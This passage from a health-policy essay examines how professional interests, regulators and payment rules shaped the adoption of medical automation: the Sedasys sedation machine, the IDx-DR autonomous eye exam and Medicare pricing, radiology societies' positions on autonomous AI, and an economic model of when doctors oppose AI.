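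| Doctors' satisfaction out of 100, colonoscopy | 92.4 | 75.8 |
| Patients' satisfaction out of 100, colonoscopy | 92.5 | 90.5 |
| Patients who became more deeply sedated than intended | 12 of 496 | 5 of 504 |

The improvement in oxygen levels was statistically significant for colonoscopy but not for upper endoscopy, and the small difference in patients' satisfaction could have been chance. None of the 496 patients on the machine had a serious adverse event, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of about one in 165.

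The FDA gave the application expedited review in April 2008 because the machine might offer an alternative to existing practice. In May 2009 an advisory panel voted 8–2 for approval with conditions. The American Society of Anesthesiologists objected at the panel's meeting. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists several objections from the society's letter to the agency, including a lack of safety data, the limits of the machine's oxygen and carbon dioxide measurements, and the machine's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness.

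In February 2010 the FDA's device centre rejected Sedasys despite the panel's vote, and the society publicly supported the decision. Five patients on the machine had slipped into general anesthesia, compared with one in the other group. The centre called this a "serious safety signal", according to the FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011). It wanted to restrict the machine to people trained in general anesthesia, which would have defeated the machine's purpose. Ethicon replied that none of the five had stopped breathing or lost oxygen. It also said that the trial had validated its training for users, but the centre wanted a separate study of the training.

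The centre also thought the trial should have compared the machine with anesthesia professionals giving propofol by hand. Ethicon said the proper comparison was with midazolam, which the machine would replace. *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*, in Becker's ASC Review, reported the company's complaint that the FDA had never mentioned a comparison with anesthesiologists before the rejection.

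Ethicon's argument supported its application better than its marketing. In a Washington Post report, *New machine could one day replace anesthesiologists* (Frankel, 2015), the general manager of Sedasys says that an anesthesiologist no longer needs to take part. The report contrasts the machine's cost of $150 to $200 per use with anesthesia fees of up to $2,000. The trial did not test whether Sedasys was as safe as an anesthesiologist, which anyone counting on those savings would want to know.

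The company appealed, which was unusual. The FDA agreed in November 2010 to review its decision, and a year later scheduled a hearing before a panel of outside experts for 14 December 2011. After further talks with the company, the agency declared the machine approvable in February 2012 and gave final approval in May 2013. Europe and Canada had approved it in May 2010, three months after the American rejection.

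### The price of approval

Ethicon won approval without a new trial. It offered a training programme that the International Society of Anaesthetic Pharmacologists had developed, and accepted a rule that an anesthesia professional must be on site and immediately available. That rule, which the 2009 advisory panel had not asked for, kept the machine out of any clinic without anesthesia staff.

The FDA approved Sedasys only for colonoscopy and upper endoscopy, in adults who were healthy or had mild illness. The machine could provide minimal to moderate sedation, in which patients still respond to speech or touch. One member of the team had to attend to the sedation and take no part in the procedure. The limits on patients and procedures already appear in the proposed use that the FDA set out in 2011, although Frankel describes them as concessions that won approval. The company had designed a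 cautious product from the start, with doses that kept to the propofol label.

The on-site rule could be revised, but the test was demanding. In a study of 866 patients, a single confirmed failure to respond to an alarm would keep the rule in place. A second study, of 7,430 patients, would count the times an anesthesia professional had to step in and rescue a patient. Two such rescues would keep the rule in place, as would a single rescue made necessary by poor training.

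The FDA held the formal veto over Sedasys, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists had no vote. The FDA's advisers had backed the machine over the society's objections. But the agency came to similar worries from its own reading of the trial, and the compromise gave anesthesia professionals a role wherever Sedasys operated.

According to Frankel, the society dropped its outright opposition once approval looked likely and pushed for restrictive guidelines instead. *ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System*, in Becker's ASC Review, reported that the society set up a committee in 2013 to examine the FDA's restrictions and planned talks with Johnson & Johnson about supervision, training and follow-up studies. At its annual meeting that October, the society held a session, advertised in Newswise's *MEDIA ALERT* (2013), to help directors of anesthesia services fit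 the machine into their hospitals' sedation rules. Johnson & Johnson announced the American launch at the society's next annual meeting, in October 2014.

Some anesthesiologists had supported the project all along. *Sedasys launches computer assisted personalized sedation system* (Becker's ASC Review, 2014) credits one of them, Randy Hickle, with the original concept. KevinMD (2013) notes that Steven Shafer, a prominent Stanford anesthesiologist, chaired the panel that guided the machine's development. Another, Talmage Egan, who disclosed consulting fees from Ethicon, argued in *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)* that the trial had shown the machine could safely produce moderate sedation.

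The society's central argument applied to more than this machine. Its *Advisory on Granting Privileges for Deep Sedation to Non-Anesthesiologist Sedation Practitioners* (2010) warned that well-meaning people without anesthesia training may not recognise how sedation can deepen into general anesthesia. A patient who is sedated too deeply may need someone to open the airway or pump air into the lungs. Sedasys could do neither, although it could stop the drug, supply more oxygen through the patient's breathing tube and sound an alarm. However, Sneyd's *Developments in procedural sedation for adults* (2022) reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that properly trained staff who are not anesthesiologists can give propofol safely, with similar outcomes.

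### What hospitals found

Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle was the only American endoscopy unit to use Sedasys on a large scale. Lin and colleagues, who worked there, reported on 2,677 colonoscopies between September 2014 and August 2015. Two patients needed brief help breathing through a mask, and no patient suffered a serious injury from the sedation. The average stay in the recovery room was 31 minutes, down from 45.6 with midazolam the year before. The share of patients who were awake when they arrived there rose from 49 to 83 percent.

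These results support the company's safety case, but the hospital had selected low-risk patients and had no complication figures from the earlier year for comparison. Five of the study's authors had consulted for Sedasys.

*The First US Clinical Experience With Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation* (Lin, Kozarek and colleagues, 2017) separately reported the hospital's first comparison, which used patients from the same period. Doctors and patients preferred the machine to midazolam for colonoscopy. For upper endoscopy, doctors rated only recovery more highly with the machine.

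At ProMedica Toledo Hospital in Ohio, Frankel watched the machine sound repeated low-oxygen warnings during one colonoscopy. A nurse had to keep telling the drowsy patient to breathe deeply, although the patient's readings were fine. The surgical services chief, who had overcome staff objections to bringing in Sedasys, still thought faster recovery would let each room handle two or three more patients a day than the current 15.

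In both hospitals the machine mainly replaced midazolam. The gastroenterologist in Toledo had usually sedated patients himself, because anesthesiologists there were hard to find.

### Why so few hospitals bought it

Only four American hospitals were using Sedasys in May 2015. In March 2016 Ethicon announced its exit from the business, saying it wanted to focus on faster-growing products. Gapinski, in *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, links the decision to a restructuring in which Johnson & Johnson planned to cut about 3,000 jobs in medical devices. The restructuring probably explains the timing, but the company would have had little reason to drop a machine that was selling well. Becker's ASC Review's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* cites disappointing sales and "tremendous pushback from anesthesiologists".

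A shortage of eligible patients is not a convincing explanation. Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013) estimated that 15 million Americans were candidates for the procedures. Even if that estimate was far too high, four hospitals could have treated only a tiny fraction of the eligible patients. The on-site rule restricted which facilities could use the machine more than it restricted which patients could be treated.

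The machine's limit to light sedation was a more serious handicap. Before the launch, Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014) warned in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation* that these procedures frequently require deep sedation. After the withdrawal, two anesthesiologists, Mahmoud and Mason (2018), gave this limit as one reason for the failure in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*. They also thought the machine dosed patients too slowly for busy upper endoscopy lists, and criticised it for being unable to deepen sedation by itself.

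The high satisfaction scores are consistent with this because the doctors who gave them were comparing Sedasys with midazolam. A gastroenterologist who already worked with an anesthesiologist was used to deeper sedation, and switching to Sedasys would have meant accepting lighter sedation and taking on more responsibility.

Such doctors had little financial reason to switch. When anesthesia is billed separately, the insurer or the patient usually pays, whereas the hospital had to pay for Sedasys. Lin and colleagues say that the company withdrew Sedasys because it could not foresee a profit, and that endoscopy practices had significant financial incentives to keep using anesthesia staff. They expected these incentives to change if insurers paid a single price for the whole colonoscopy, including sedation.

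A hospital that used midazolam had a different problem, which was that the machine could cost more than it saved. Virginia Mason cut overtime in its recovery room by 32 percent and saved about $14,000 a month. It did about 223 colonoscopies a month, so it saved about $63 on each, less than half of the $150 to $200 that Frankel gives as the machine's cost per use. To cover the rest, a hospital would have had to fit in more patients or attract them from competitors.

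Stricter insurers did not necessarily help Sedasys. Kaiser Permanente, which both runs hospitals and insures patients, covers anesthesia staff for endoscopy only when doctors document a medical need. For patients without a documented need, that rule removes the expensive alternative to Sedasys but leaves a cheap one, midazolam.

Meanwhile, the share of outpatient colonoscopies in the United States involving anesthesia staff rose from 16.7 percent in 2006 to 58.1 percent in 2015, according to Sneyd. He links the increase to the restriction of propofol to anesthesia professionals, and says it added considerable expense with minimal effect on the quality of the procedures. Those quality measures do not show whether patients were safer or more comfortable.

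The increase shows that demand for anesthesia staff grew strongly throughout the dispute. The three years between rejection and approval may therefore have cost the company more than three years of sales, because many endoscopists had become used to deeper sedation by the time they could buy the machine. However, the increase does not measure the effect of blocking Sedasys, because it began before the company applied for approval and a machine in four hospitals could hardly have altered a national figure.

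Practice in other countries suggests that the American arrangement is not medically necessary. *Autonomous Nervous Response During Sedation in Colonoscopy* reports that German doctors used propofol in 97 percent of sedated colonoscopies, and that nurses there commonly give it. *Trends and Variations in Colonoscopy Sedation* found that 89 percent of Dutch colonoscopies in 2024 used midazolam or opioids and only 10 percent used propofol. Sedasys would have had less to offer in either country. The American restriction on who could give propofol created much of the machine's market, but the concern behind the restriction also delayed the machine's approval and limited where it could be sold.

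The anesthesiologists' resistance probably explains part of the three-year delay and of the on-site rule, though the FDA had its own evidence for both. It explains less of why almost no hospitals bought the machine after 2014, when any hospital with anesthesia staff could. Payment and light sedation seem to have been the larger causes then, although opposition inside hospitals, like the objections in Toledo, may have put off some buyers.

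After Virginia Mason lost Sedasys, it did not return to midazolam. Towards the end of 2016, its nurses began giving propofol through ordinary hospital pumps, following the machine's dosing and safety rules. They had treated more than 200 patients this way by the time Lin and colleagues wrote their study, which two members of the hospital's anesthesia department co-wrote. The practice bypassed both the label and the approved machine.

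## The automated eye exam and Medicare's payment code

Hospitals had to pay for Sedasys out of their own budgets. The maker of IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI cleared in the United States, wanted insurers to pay for each use. That required a billing code and a price, and several bodies with no role in judging the device's safety had a say in both.

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, is software that detects diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. Clinic staff photograph the back of each eye, and the software determines whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist. No doctor reviews the diagnosis. The FDA authorised the system in 2018 for adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. In the main trial, which enrolled 900 primary care patients, the software detected 87.2 percent of the patients with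 more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of the others, according to the trade journal Retinal Physician.

Early treatment can prevent most blindness from diabetes, but fewer than two-thirds of American adults with the disease get the yearly eye exam that doctors recommend. Offering the exam at visits patients already make could reach many of the rest.

### From clearance to payment

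| Step | Who decides | Result for the eye exam |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance for sale | FDA | Authorised in 2018 |
| Billing code | A panel of the American Medical Association | Code 92229, from January 2021 |
| Recommended value | A committee of medical specialty societies | A $25 fee for the software, as part of the price |
| Medicare price | Medicare's agency or its regional contractors | $28.42 to $55 in early 2021, about $45 nationally from 2022 |
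| Private coverage | Each insurer | Varies |

Once the FDA has cleared a device, clinics bill insurers for its use with Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) codes, each of which stands for a service. The federal government has made CPT the national standard, but the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organisation, owns the codes. The AMA's CPT Editorial Panel, mostly physicians, decides which services get a code.

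The panel gives many new technologies a temporary code, which lets the American Medical Association (AMA) collect data on their use for five years. The eye exam received a permanent code, 92229. *Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI through U.S. insurance claims* (Wu, Wu et al., 2023) found billing codes for 16 AI procedures, and all except the eye exam had only temporary codes. The AMA also sorts medical software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous classes, and uses 92229 as its example of the autonomous class.

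Another AMA committee, the Relative Value Scale Update Committee (RUC), then recommends what a service is worth. Most of its members represent specialty societies. According to the AMA, the RUC has reviewed services that make up 98 percent of Medicare's spending under its physician fee schedule. For 2022, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, accepted 77 percent of the committee's values for doctors' work and nearly all of its figures for direct costs.

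The AMA's panel could have stopped the eye exam at this stage by refusing it a code. The RUC has influence but no veto, because CMS can disregard its advice.

CMS sets a price by adding up relative values for a doctor's work, the practice's expenses and malpractice insurance, then multiplying the total by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. Wu and colleagues report that the AI exam has a value of 0 for doctors' work and 1.34 for expenses. A comparable remote exam that a doctor reads has an expense value of 0.53. At the 2026 conversion factor of $33.40, the AI exam's 1.34 is worth $44.76. *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026) reports that the factor will fall to $32.63 in 2027, which would reduce the amount to $43.72 if the relative value stayed the same.

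If CMS sets no national price, the regional contractors that process Medicare claims set their own. Private insurers make their own decisions about coverage and payment, but Abramoff, Dai and Zou (2024), in *Scaling Adoption of Medical AI*, say these insurers are often quick to follow Medicare. Michael Abramoff founded Digital Diagnostics, which makes LumineticsCore. The company likewise describes Medicare's policies as a possible standard for other payers.

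At most of these steps, the developer has no income if the institution responsible does not act. Abramoff and colleagues cite Pear Therapeutics, which sold software for treating patients. It had regulatory approvals and evidence that patients benefited, but insurers did not pay for its products and it went bankrupt in 2023.

### Why Medicare struggled to price software

The RUC recommended that Medicare's price for the eye exam include a $25 "per click" fee, which a clinic would pay the developer for each analysis. CMS declined to set a value for the fee and left its contractors to set the price of the whole exam. In its *Summary of Policies in the Calendar Year (CY) 2021 Medicare Physician Fee* (2020), CMS agreed that payment should cover the cost of AI but said that its formula for practice expenses did not account well for such costs.

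The formula separates the direct costs of a particular patient's care (staff time, supplies and the use of equipment) from indirect costs such as rent and administration. It estimates indirect costs partly from direct ones, on the assumption that a service with more staff and equipment also needs more space and management.

Suppose Medicare's payment formula adds 60 cents of overhead for every dollar of direct cost. If CMS treated a $25 software fee as a direct cost, the clinic would receive another $15 for rent and administration, even though the software takes up no space. If CMS treated the fee as overhead, it would become part of a general average and do little to raise the price of the eye exam. The averages also came from a survey of medical practices in 2007 and 2008, before any such AI service existed.

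*CMS 2021* (2026), which reproduces part of the agency's rule for 2022, records the argument that followed. Commenters objected that medical software needs upgrades, security work and FDA oversight just as hardware does. They also listed services for which CMS already counted software as a direct cost. CMS conceded that it had done so, for example with a program that works with an ultrasound machine. It was more hesitant about software with no physical equipment attached, because its formula might add overhead that nobody had incurred.

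The contractors set very different prices. In March 2021 the American Academy of Ophthalmology reported that WPS would pay $55, while Novitas, which covered 11 states, and First Coast, which covered Florida, would each pay $54.51. CGS would pay only $29.45 in Ohio and $28.42 in Kentucky, which had the country's fifth-highest rate of diabetes among adults. After a $25 software fee, a Kentucky clinic would have had $3.42 left for the camera and the staff.

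For 2022, CMS set a national price for the eye exam by giving it the same value as code 92325, which covers the modification of a contact lens. CMS considered this the best available way to reflect what clinics were spending. The resulting rate of $45.36 was about 60 percent higher than Kentucky's but 17 percent lower than what Novitas and First Coast had been paying, so clinics in those regions gained certainty about the price but received less per exam.

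Medicare had the same difficulty with other digital services. Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS Releases Physician Fee Schedule* (2020) notes that CMS also left a heart-monitoring patch to regional pricing for 2021 because it could not set an accurate national price. Regional pricing did not prevent wide use, however, when the payment was high enough. In 2019, Medicare paid for about 240,000 uses of such patches, at an average of $311 each, under a temporary code with no national price.

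CMS is still looking for a better method. It asked for comments on paying for software in its rule for 2026, according to HFMA's *Healthcare Reimbursement News*. The Endocrine Society reports that, for the same year, CMS declined to use a new AMA survey of practice costs, citing low response rates and a small sample. *CMS Issues CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (Hananoki, Bucshon and Franco, 2026) describes a July 2026 proposal to phase out, over two years, an index that depends on the old survey.

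In the same proposal, CMS asked for alternatives to the AMA's coding system and the RUC, which could eventually take both steps away from doctors' organisations. But for ten codes covering software that analyses laboratory results, CMS proposed regional pricing again, according to the American Medical Association's *2027 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Proposed Rule Summary* (2026).

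### How many patients get the exam

Wu and colleagues, whose study later appeared in *NEJM AI*, searched 16 billion insurance claims from January 2015 to June 2023. Most came from commercial plans and were for people under 65. They found 15,097 claims for the AI eye exam, all from the 29 months after its code took effect. The only AI procedure with more claims was software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan, which had 67,306 since 2018. Twelve of the 16 procedures had fewer than 1,000.

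Monthly claims for the eye exam grew rapidly. Abramoff and colleagues point out that the upturn came immediately after Medicare set a national price, and they see this as evidence that payment drives adoption. But the national price lowered payment in some regions, so the effect, if real, may have come from certainty about payment and from private insurers following Medicare.

*Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) describes a cohort study from *JAMA Ophthalmology* with less encouraging results, based on patient records from 62 American healthcare organisations. Among 4.96 million people with diabetes seen between 2019 and 2023, only 3,440 had the AI exam, fewer than one in 1,000. Its use stayed flat, at 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023. Over the same period, the use of remote exams read by people nearly tripled, although Medicare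 paid less for them.

The two studies cover different patients, so both trends could be correct. More than 80 percent of the cohort's AI patients lived in the South, compared with 40 percent of patients who had other kinds of imaging. A few large adopters may therefore account for much of the use, and the trend could change if one health system started or stopped using the AI exam. Still, flat use after 2021 suggests that clinics had not mainly been waiting for a national price.

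Both studies also miss clinics that use the exam without billing for it. Medicare and private health plans reward providers for examining enough of their diabetic patients, and the AI exam counts towards those targets. Abramoff and colleagues say that many providers use it mainly for this purpose and forgo the fee. One Californian clinic told Abramoff that the rewards could be worth up to ten times the fee per patient. These programmes have their own rules about which exams count, but the developer got them to accept the AI exam faster than it got a fee, which gave providers a partial way around the CPT panel and the fee schedule.

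The bonuses are less predictable than a fee. One Medicare measure requires a provider to examine at least 80 percent of its diabetic patients, so a clinic that goes from 60 to 75 percent typically earns nothing extra.

Wu and colleagues found that 32 percent of the postcodes where providers used medical AI had a median household income above $100,000, compared with 17 percent for a sample of ordinary claims. The 32 percent figure covers all AI procedures, including expensive heart scans. The eye exam may reach a different population, since almost half the patients who had the AI exam in the *JAMA Ophthalmology* cohort were Black, compared with about a quarter of those who had other imaging.

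### Why ophthalmologists wanted higher payment

The American Academy of Ophthalmology had objected to regional pricing from the start because the process was slower and less certain. It recommended a rate to the contractors and publicly criticised CGS for paying less. Its reasons included patients' access to screening in Ohio and Kentucky and the lower payments ophthalmologists there would receive when they used the exam themselves.

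Ophthalmologists also had reason to welcome other doctors using the software, because it sends them patients. Suppose a clinic examines 1,000 people with diabetes, 100 of whom have more than mild retinopathy. At the accuracy measured in the trial, the software would refer 87 of them, plus about 84 people who do not have it. Specialists would see 171 people, many of whom might otherwise have had no eye exam that year, and could bill for those visits and any treatment.

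Ophthalmologists had little income to lose from IDx-DR. In 2019 Medicare paid about $16 or $37 for a remote retinal exam, depending on the code, according to an earlier article in Retinal Physician. IDx-DR left treatment to ophthalmologists and sent them more patients to treat, whereas Sedasys had threatened anesthesiologists' fees. Radiologists bill for reading images, so they have a different stake in how insurers pay for AI.

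This fits Fooken and colleagues' argument that a profession supports AI as long as AI adds to the profession's paid work. The academy's medical case was also sound, provided patients did not mistake the test for a full eye exam. The software checks for diabetic retinopathy and can miss other diseases that an ophthalmologist would notice.

A referral helps only if the patient attends the appointment. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,745 adults with diabetes at Johns Hopkins primary care sites. Doctors referred some of them to the university's eye institute, and others were referred because the AI found disease or could not produce a diagnosis. The researchers used statistical weighting to make the groups more alike in medical and social circumstances.

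In the study, AI screening was associated with more visits to eye specialists by African-American patients, who have tended to miss yearly exams and to arrive with more severe disease. The association was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02), but the analysis was exploratory and nobody had assigned patients to the AI exam at random. Clinics that adopted it may have differed from others in ways that the weighting did not correct for. Abramoff also co-wrote the study.

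An earlier randomised trial offers stronger evidence, but only on whether offering the AI exam during a clinic visit increases screening. Among young people with diabetes, all of those offered the exam this way completed it, compared with 22 percent of those given an ordinary referral for an eye exam. Completing the exam does not guarantee that a patient with disease gets treatment.

### Payment and other obstacles

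Payment probably explains the exam's slow start better than it explains low use after 2022. Almost four years passed between the FDA's authorisation and a national Medicare price. The exam had no billing code of its own before 2021, and in 2021 a clinic's fee depended heavily on its region.

The national price may still be too low for some clinics. If a developer charges the $25 that the RUC recommended, about $20 remains for the clinic's other costs. A clinic that spent $10,000 a year on a camera and training would need nearly 500 exams a year to recover it, before paying anyone to take the photographs.

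A remote screening programme with human readers, which the University of California, Davis, began in 2018, suggests that this problem is realistic. The programme cost about $41 per patient, but insurers paid an average of only $19.86. It could cover its costs only by counting a projected $43 per patient in quality bonuses, along with income from referrals to the university's own eye centre. A small independent practice with no eye centre would not have that referral income. The programme did raise the share of patients screened from 49 to 63 percent.

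Clinics avoided low fees for remote exams by billing them under a code for ordinary retinal photography, which paid more. *Retinal Physician* reports that they billed nearly 90 percent of remote retinal exams outside eye clinics this way between 2011 and 2020. But the share of remote exams that insurers covered fell from 88 percent in 2011 to 47 percent in 2020.

A high price does not guarantee use either. Wu and colleagues found only 2,428 claims for an AI analysis of liver scans, even though one large insurer paid a median of about $693 for it. Clinics also need patients who would benefit, staff who can operate the system and confidence in the result.

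Camera requirements are one practical obstacle. *Retinal Telescreening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a coverage policy from the insurer BlueChoice HealthPlan, lists IDx-DR as cleared for use with one Topcon camera, and a competing system, EyeArt, with two Canon models. Using either system with another camera would be off-label, so a clinic that already owned a different camera might have to buy a second one.

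Then the staff must take usable photographs. In a study of AI screening in Thailand, the software rejected 8 to 39 percent of images for poor quality, and bad lighting and slow internet disrupted the work. At Johns Hopkins, a failed reading led to a referral, which is cautious but sends the patient to a specialist, a visit that screening was meant to spare healthy people. Clinics also have to connect the system to their medical records and fit the exam into a visit.

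Payers have some reason to be cautious about quality. In a comparison of seven algorithms on images from 23,724 American veterans, sensitivity ranged from 51 to 86 percent, and most of the algorithms performed no better than human graders. In a later English test, eight systems detected between 95.8 and 99.5 percent of cases of the most dangerous form of the disease, compared with 96.4 percent for the first human grader. But they also wrongly flagged between 4.3 and 61.4 percent of healthy patients, depending on the system. A single fee for every system gives a clinic little reason to choose one of the better ones.

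England achieves high screening rates without autonomous AI. Human graders read the photographs for its national programme, which screens about 2.2 million people a year and reached nearly 83 percent of those invited in 2017–18. The programme has not widely adopted AI, although no CPT panel or fee committee blocks it there and researchers estimate that using it to sort images could save £8 million to £10 million a year. Scotland introduced automated sorting in 2011, and Singapore now uses AI nationwide in a semi-automated system with human graders.

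## Radiology: from supporting AI to opposing it

Radiologists earn fees by interpreting scans and writing reports on them. Software that takes measurements from a scan saves them time on a report they still bill for, but software that reports on the scan without a radiologist removes their fee. American radiology societies have welcomed the first kind of AI and resisted the second, citing patient safety. Fooken and colleagues' model of AI adoption shows how concern for income could lead a profession to the same position.

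### The radiology societies and the FDA

In February 2020 the FDA held a workshop on AI in medical imaging. The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the two main societies in the field, sent joint comments that June. Fooken and colleagues recount that the societies supported assistive AI but opposed software that interprets scans without a doctor's confirmation. They objected even to software that only identifies normal scans, because those scans would bypass the radiologist.

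AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* gives the two radiology societies' safety reasons. Researchers had no established criteria for checking that an algorithm tested at one hospital would work at another, where the scanners and settings might differ. Published studies also suggested that algorithms often performed poorly on mixed patient populations. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Leaders Urge Proceeding with Caution with Autonomous AI*, the societies thought the FDA probably could not ensure that such systems were safe without stricter testing and surveillance.

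They did suggest, in a proposal quoted by Radiology Business, that autonomy could start with software that detects signs of undiagnosed chronic disease on scans taken for other reasons. This is a cautious choice, since a patient whose disease the software misses is usually no worse off than before. It would also cost radiologists little income, because they do not normally bill for this search. In 2024 the two societies joined others in a statement that, according to RSNA, included ways to assess whether AI tools were suitable for "possible autonomous function".

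The next dispute concerned assistive AI. In October 2025 a representative of the company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt some imaging software from review before sale. The exemption would have covered programs that detect or diagnose disease or move urgent scans up the queue. Makers that already had clearance for a similar product could have sold new ones without waiting for the FDA to approve each one.

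RSNA (2026) opposed the petition. It argued that imaging AI can fail silently, by missing a tumour or delaying a diagnosis, and that success with mammograms does not show that a company can build software for lung scans. It considered monitoring after sale too weak to replace the FDA's review. But it also criticised rules that "lock" a model once it is on the market, and wanted to let companies update their software under plans agreed with the FDA in advance.

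In its comments to the FDA, the ACR (2026) set conditions for an exemption. It wanted companies to sell exempted software only to sites that reported the software's performance to an independent national registry, and gave its own as an example. It also wanted the main users to be people who could interpret the images without the software. In that case, it suggested, the FDA could stop requiring proof that the software improves doctors' readings and instead test the accuracy of the software alone. The ACR described the purpose of such software as "augmenting—rather than substituting for—expert clinical judgment".

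The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes the reasons. The agency had looked at all the products it cleared in one category of this software over several years. It had put every application on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results, and many of the companies already had a similar product on the market. This is good evidence for the societies' safety concern, and it comes from an agency that does not earn fees from reading scans.

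The FDA also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists readily notice when the software goes wrong. When a program flags a spot on a mammogram, for example, the doctor often cannot tell whether it is cancer without a biopsy. This was a reason to keep the FDA's review, but it also implies that a radiologist's check of the output protects patients less than one might expect.

The societies' position has become more detailed since 2020, but they still want a qualified doctor to be responsible for the reading. The ACR's condition about users would rule out arrangements like the automated eye exam, in which a primary care clinic relies on software to do something its own staff cannot.

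### How support turns into opposition

The model of Fooken and colleagues concerns doctors whom an insurer or public programme pays for each service. A "review" is a doctor's paid interpretation and written report. The doctors' gain from each case in which the payer switches to care with AI is

*s*(*q*) = *b*Φ(*q*) − *θe*Φ(*q* − *δ*).

Here *q* is the AI's capability relative to the difficulty of a typical report. Difficulty is normally distributed across reports. Φ(*q*) is the share of reports whose difficulty is below *q*, so at *q* = 0 the AI can assist with half of them. The doctors save *b* on each case the AI can assist with.

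The second term is the income they lose. *θ* is the margin on a review, or the fee minus what the doctor's time would be worth in other work. *e* is the number of reviews per case AI could eventually replace. *δ* is the extra capability AI needs to do a report alone rather than assist a doctor. Assistance comes first because a doctor can catch an AI assistant's mistakes, while an autonomous system has to be accurate enough to go unchecked.

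In the paper's example, *b* = 1/4, *e* = 1, *δ* = 1 and *θ* = 1/2, in units where the fee for a review is 1. If the fee is $100, the doctor's margin is $50 and assistance saves $25. On a single report, the doctor would gain $25 once the AI could assist and end up $25 worse off once the AI could replace the doctor. Averaging over reports of different difficulty makes the change gradual.

| AI capability (*q*) | Reports AI can assist with | Reports AI can replace | Savings per case | Income lost per case | Doctors' gain per case |
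|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 2% | $3.97 | $1.14 | $2.83 |
| −0.19 | 42% | 12% | $10.62 | $5.85 | $4.77 |
| 0.686 | 75% | 38% | $18.84 | $18.84 | $0 |
| 1 | 84% | 50% | $21.03 | $25.00 | −$3.97 |
| 2 | 98% | 84% | $24.43 | $42.07 | −$17.64 |
| Very high | 100% | 100% | $25.00 | $50.00 | −$25.00 |

The doctors gain most at *q* = −0.19. Beyond that point, they lose more from having fewer reviews than they save with each improvement in the AI, although they are still better off than without it. They start to oppose it at *q* = 0.686, when it can replace 38 percent of their reports.

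The doctors oppose AI only if *θe* is larger than *b*, meaning the income AI eventually takes away exceeds the savings it brings. If assistance saved $60 per case instead of $25, they would never have a financial reason to object. Fooken and colleagues think opposition is plausible in screening, where most scans are normal. Autonomous AI would eliminate the reading of normal scans, which AI assistance only shortens.

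Doctors oppose a product sooner if it replaces more of their reviews, and support it for longer if it saves them more time. If doctors influence payers, payers will therefore tend to favour software that measures tumours over software that clears normal scans, even when both are equally valuable to patients.

### Why better AI can widen the gap

The payer in the model chooses what share of cases to cover with AI. It takes account of patients, who fund their care through taxes and premiums, and of doctors, who influence it through lobbying, advice and public statements. It maximises the doctors' gain plus *λ* times the value to patients. In the example, *λ* is 3/4, so the payer will give up a dollar of benefit to patients if doctors gain at least 75 cents.

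The payer switches cases to AI in order of benefit to patients, starting with the largest. A payer that cared only about patients would continue until the next case brought them no benefit. If doctors lose money on each case, the payer stops sooner, when the value of the next case to patients is −*s*(*q*)/*λ*. At *q* = 1 this is $3.97 divided by 0.75, or about $5. At *q* = 2 it is about $24, so patients lose more from each case that the payer declines to switch.

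With the other parameters set to the paper's values, the best level of adoption for patients rises from 48 to 52 percent of cases as *q* goes from 1 to 2, but actual adoption falls from 46 to 40 percent. As *q* rises further, actual adoption recovers to about 46 percent, while the best level for patients approaches 62.5 percent. Better AI is worth more to patients, but it also takes more income from doctors, which gives them a stronger reason to resist.

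Before doctors turn against AI, their influence increases its coverage. At *q* = −0.19, the payer covers AI in about 3 percentage points more cases than would be best for patients, because doctors profit from it.

### Reviews that patients would not choose

So far an independent body has set the number of human reviews at the level best for patients. If the payer sets this number too, it can require more reviews than patients would want, which compensates doctors for some of the income they lose to AI.

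In the example, the payer requires one extra radiologist's report for every six AI-read scans. At *q* = 2, patients would want a report on about 16 of every 100 AI-read scans, but the payer requires about 33. Per AI-read scan, the extra reports cost patients $16.67 and give them health benefits worth $11.11, so patients are $5.56 worse off, while the doctors gain $8.33.

Paying the doctors that $8.33 directly would cost patients more, because patients would get no extra reports in return. Fooken and colleagues add that voters may be less likely to notice an unnecessary review than a direct payment.

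The extra reviews also make doctors more willing to accept AI. Adoption rises by almost 3 percentage points, and the payer does not fall short of the level that is best for patients until *q* is about 1.01. But patients pay for the unnecessary reviews in every AI case. In the main example, they are worse off at every level of capability than when an independent body sets the review requirement.

The unnecessary reviews in the model resemble the firemen's jobs on diesel locomotives. But other reviews in it are worth their cost, so a review requirement alone does not show that doctors have too much influence.

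### Assumptions and other explanations

Fooken and colleagues' model is theoretical. They collected no data, chose the values to illustrate the argument, and say they do not attribute motives to particular decisions. They cite evidence that doctors can influence policy, including a study showing that specialties closer to Medicare's fee committee get higher prices. Another study links physician groups' political spending to state laws on what other health workers may do.

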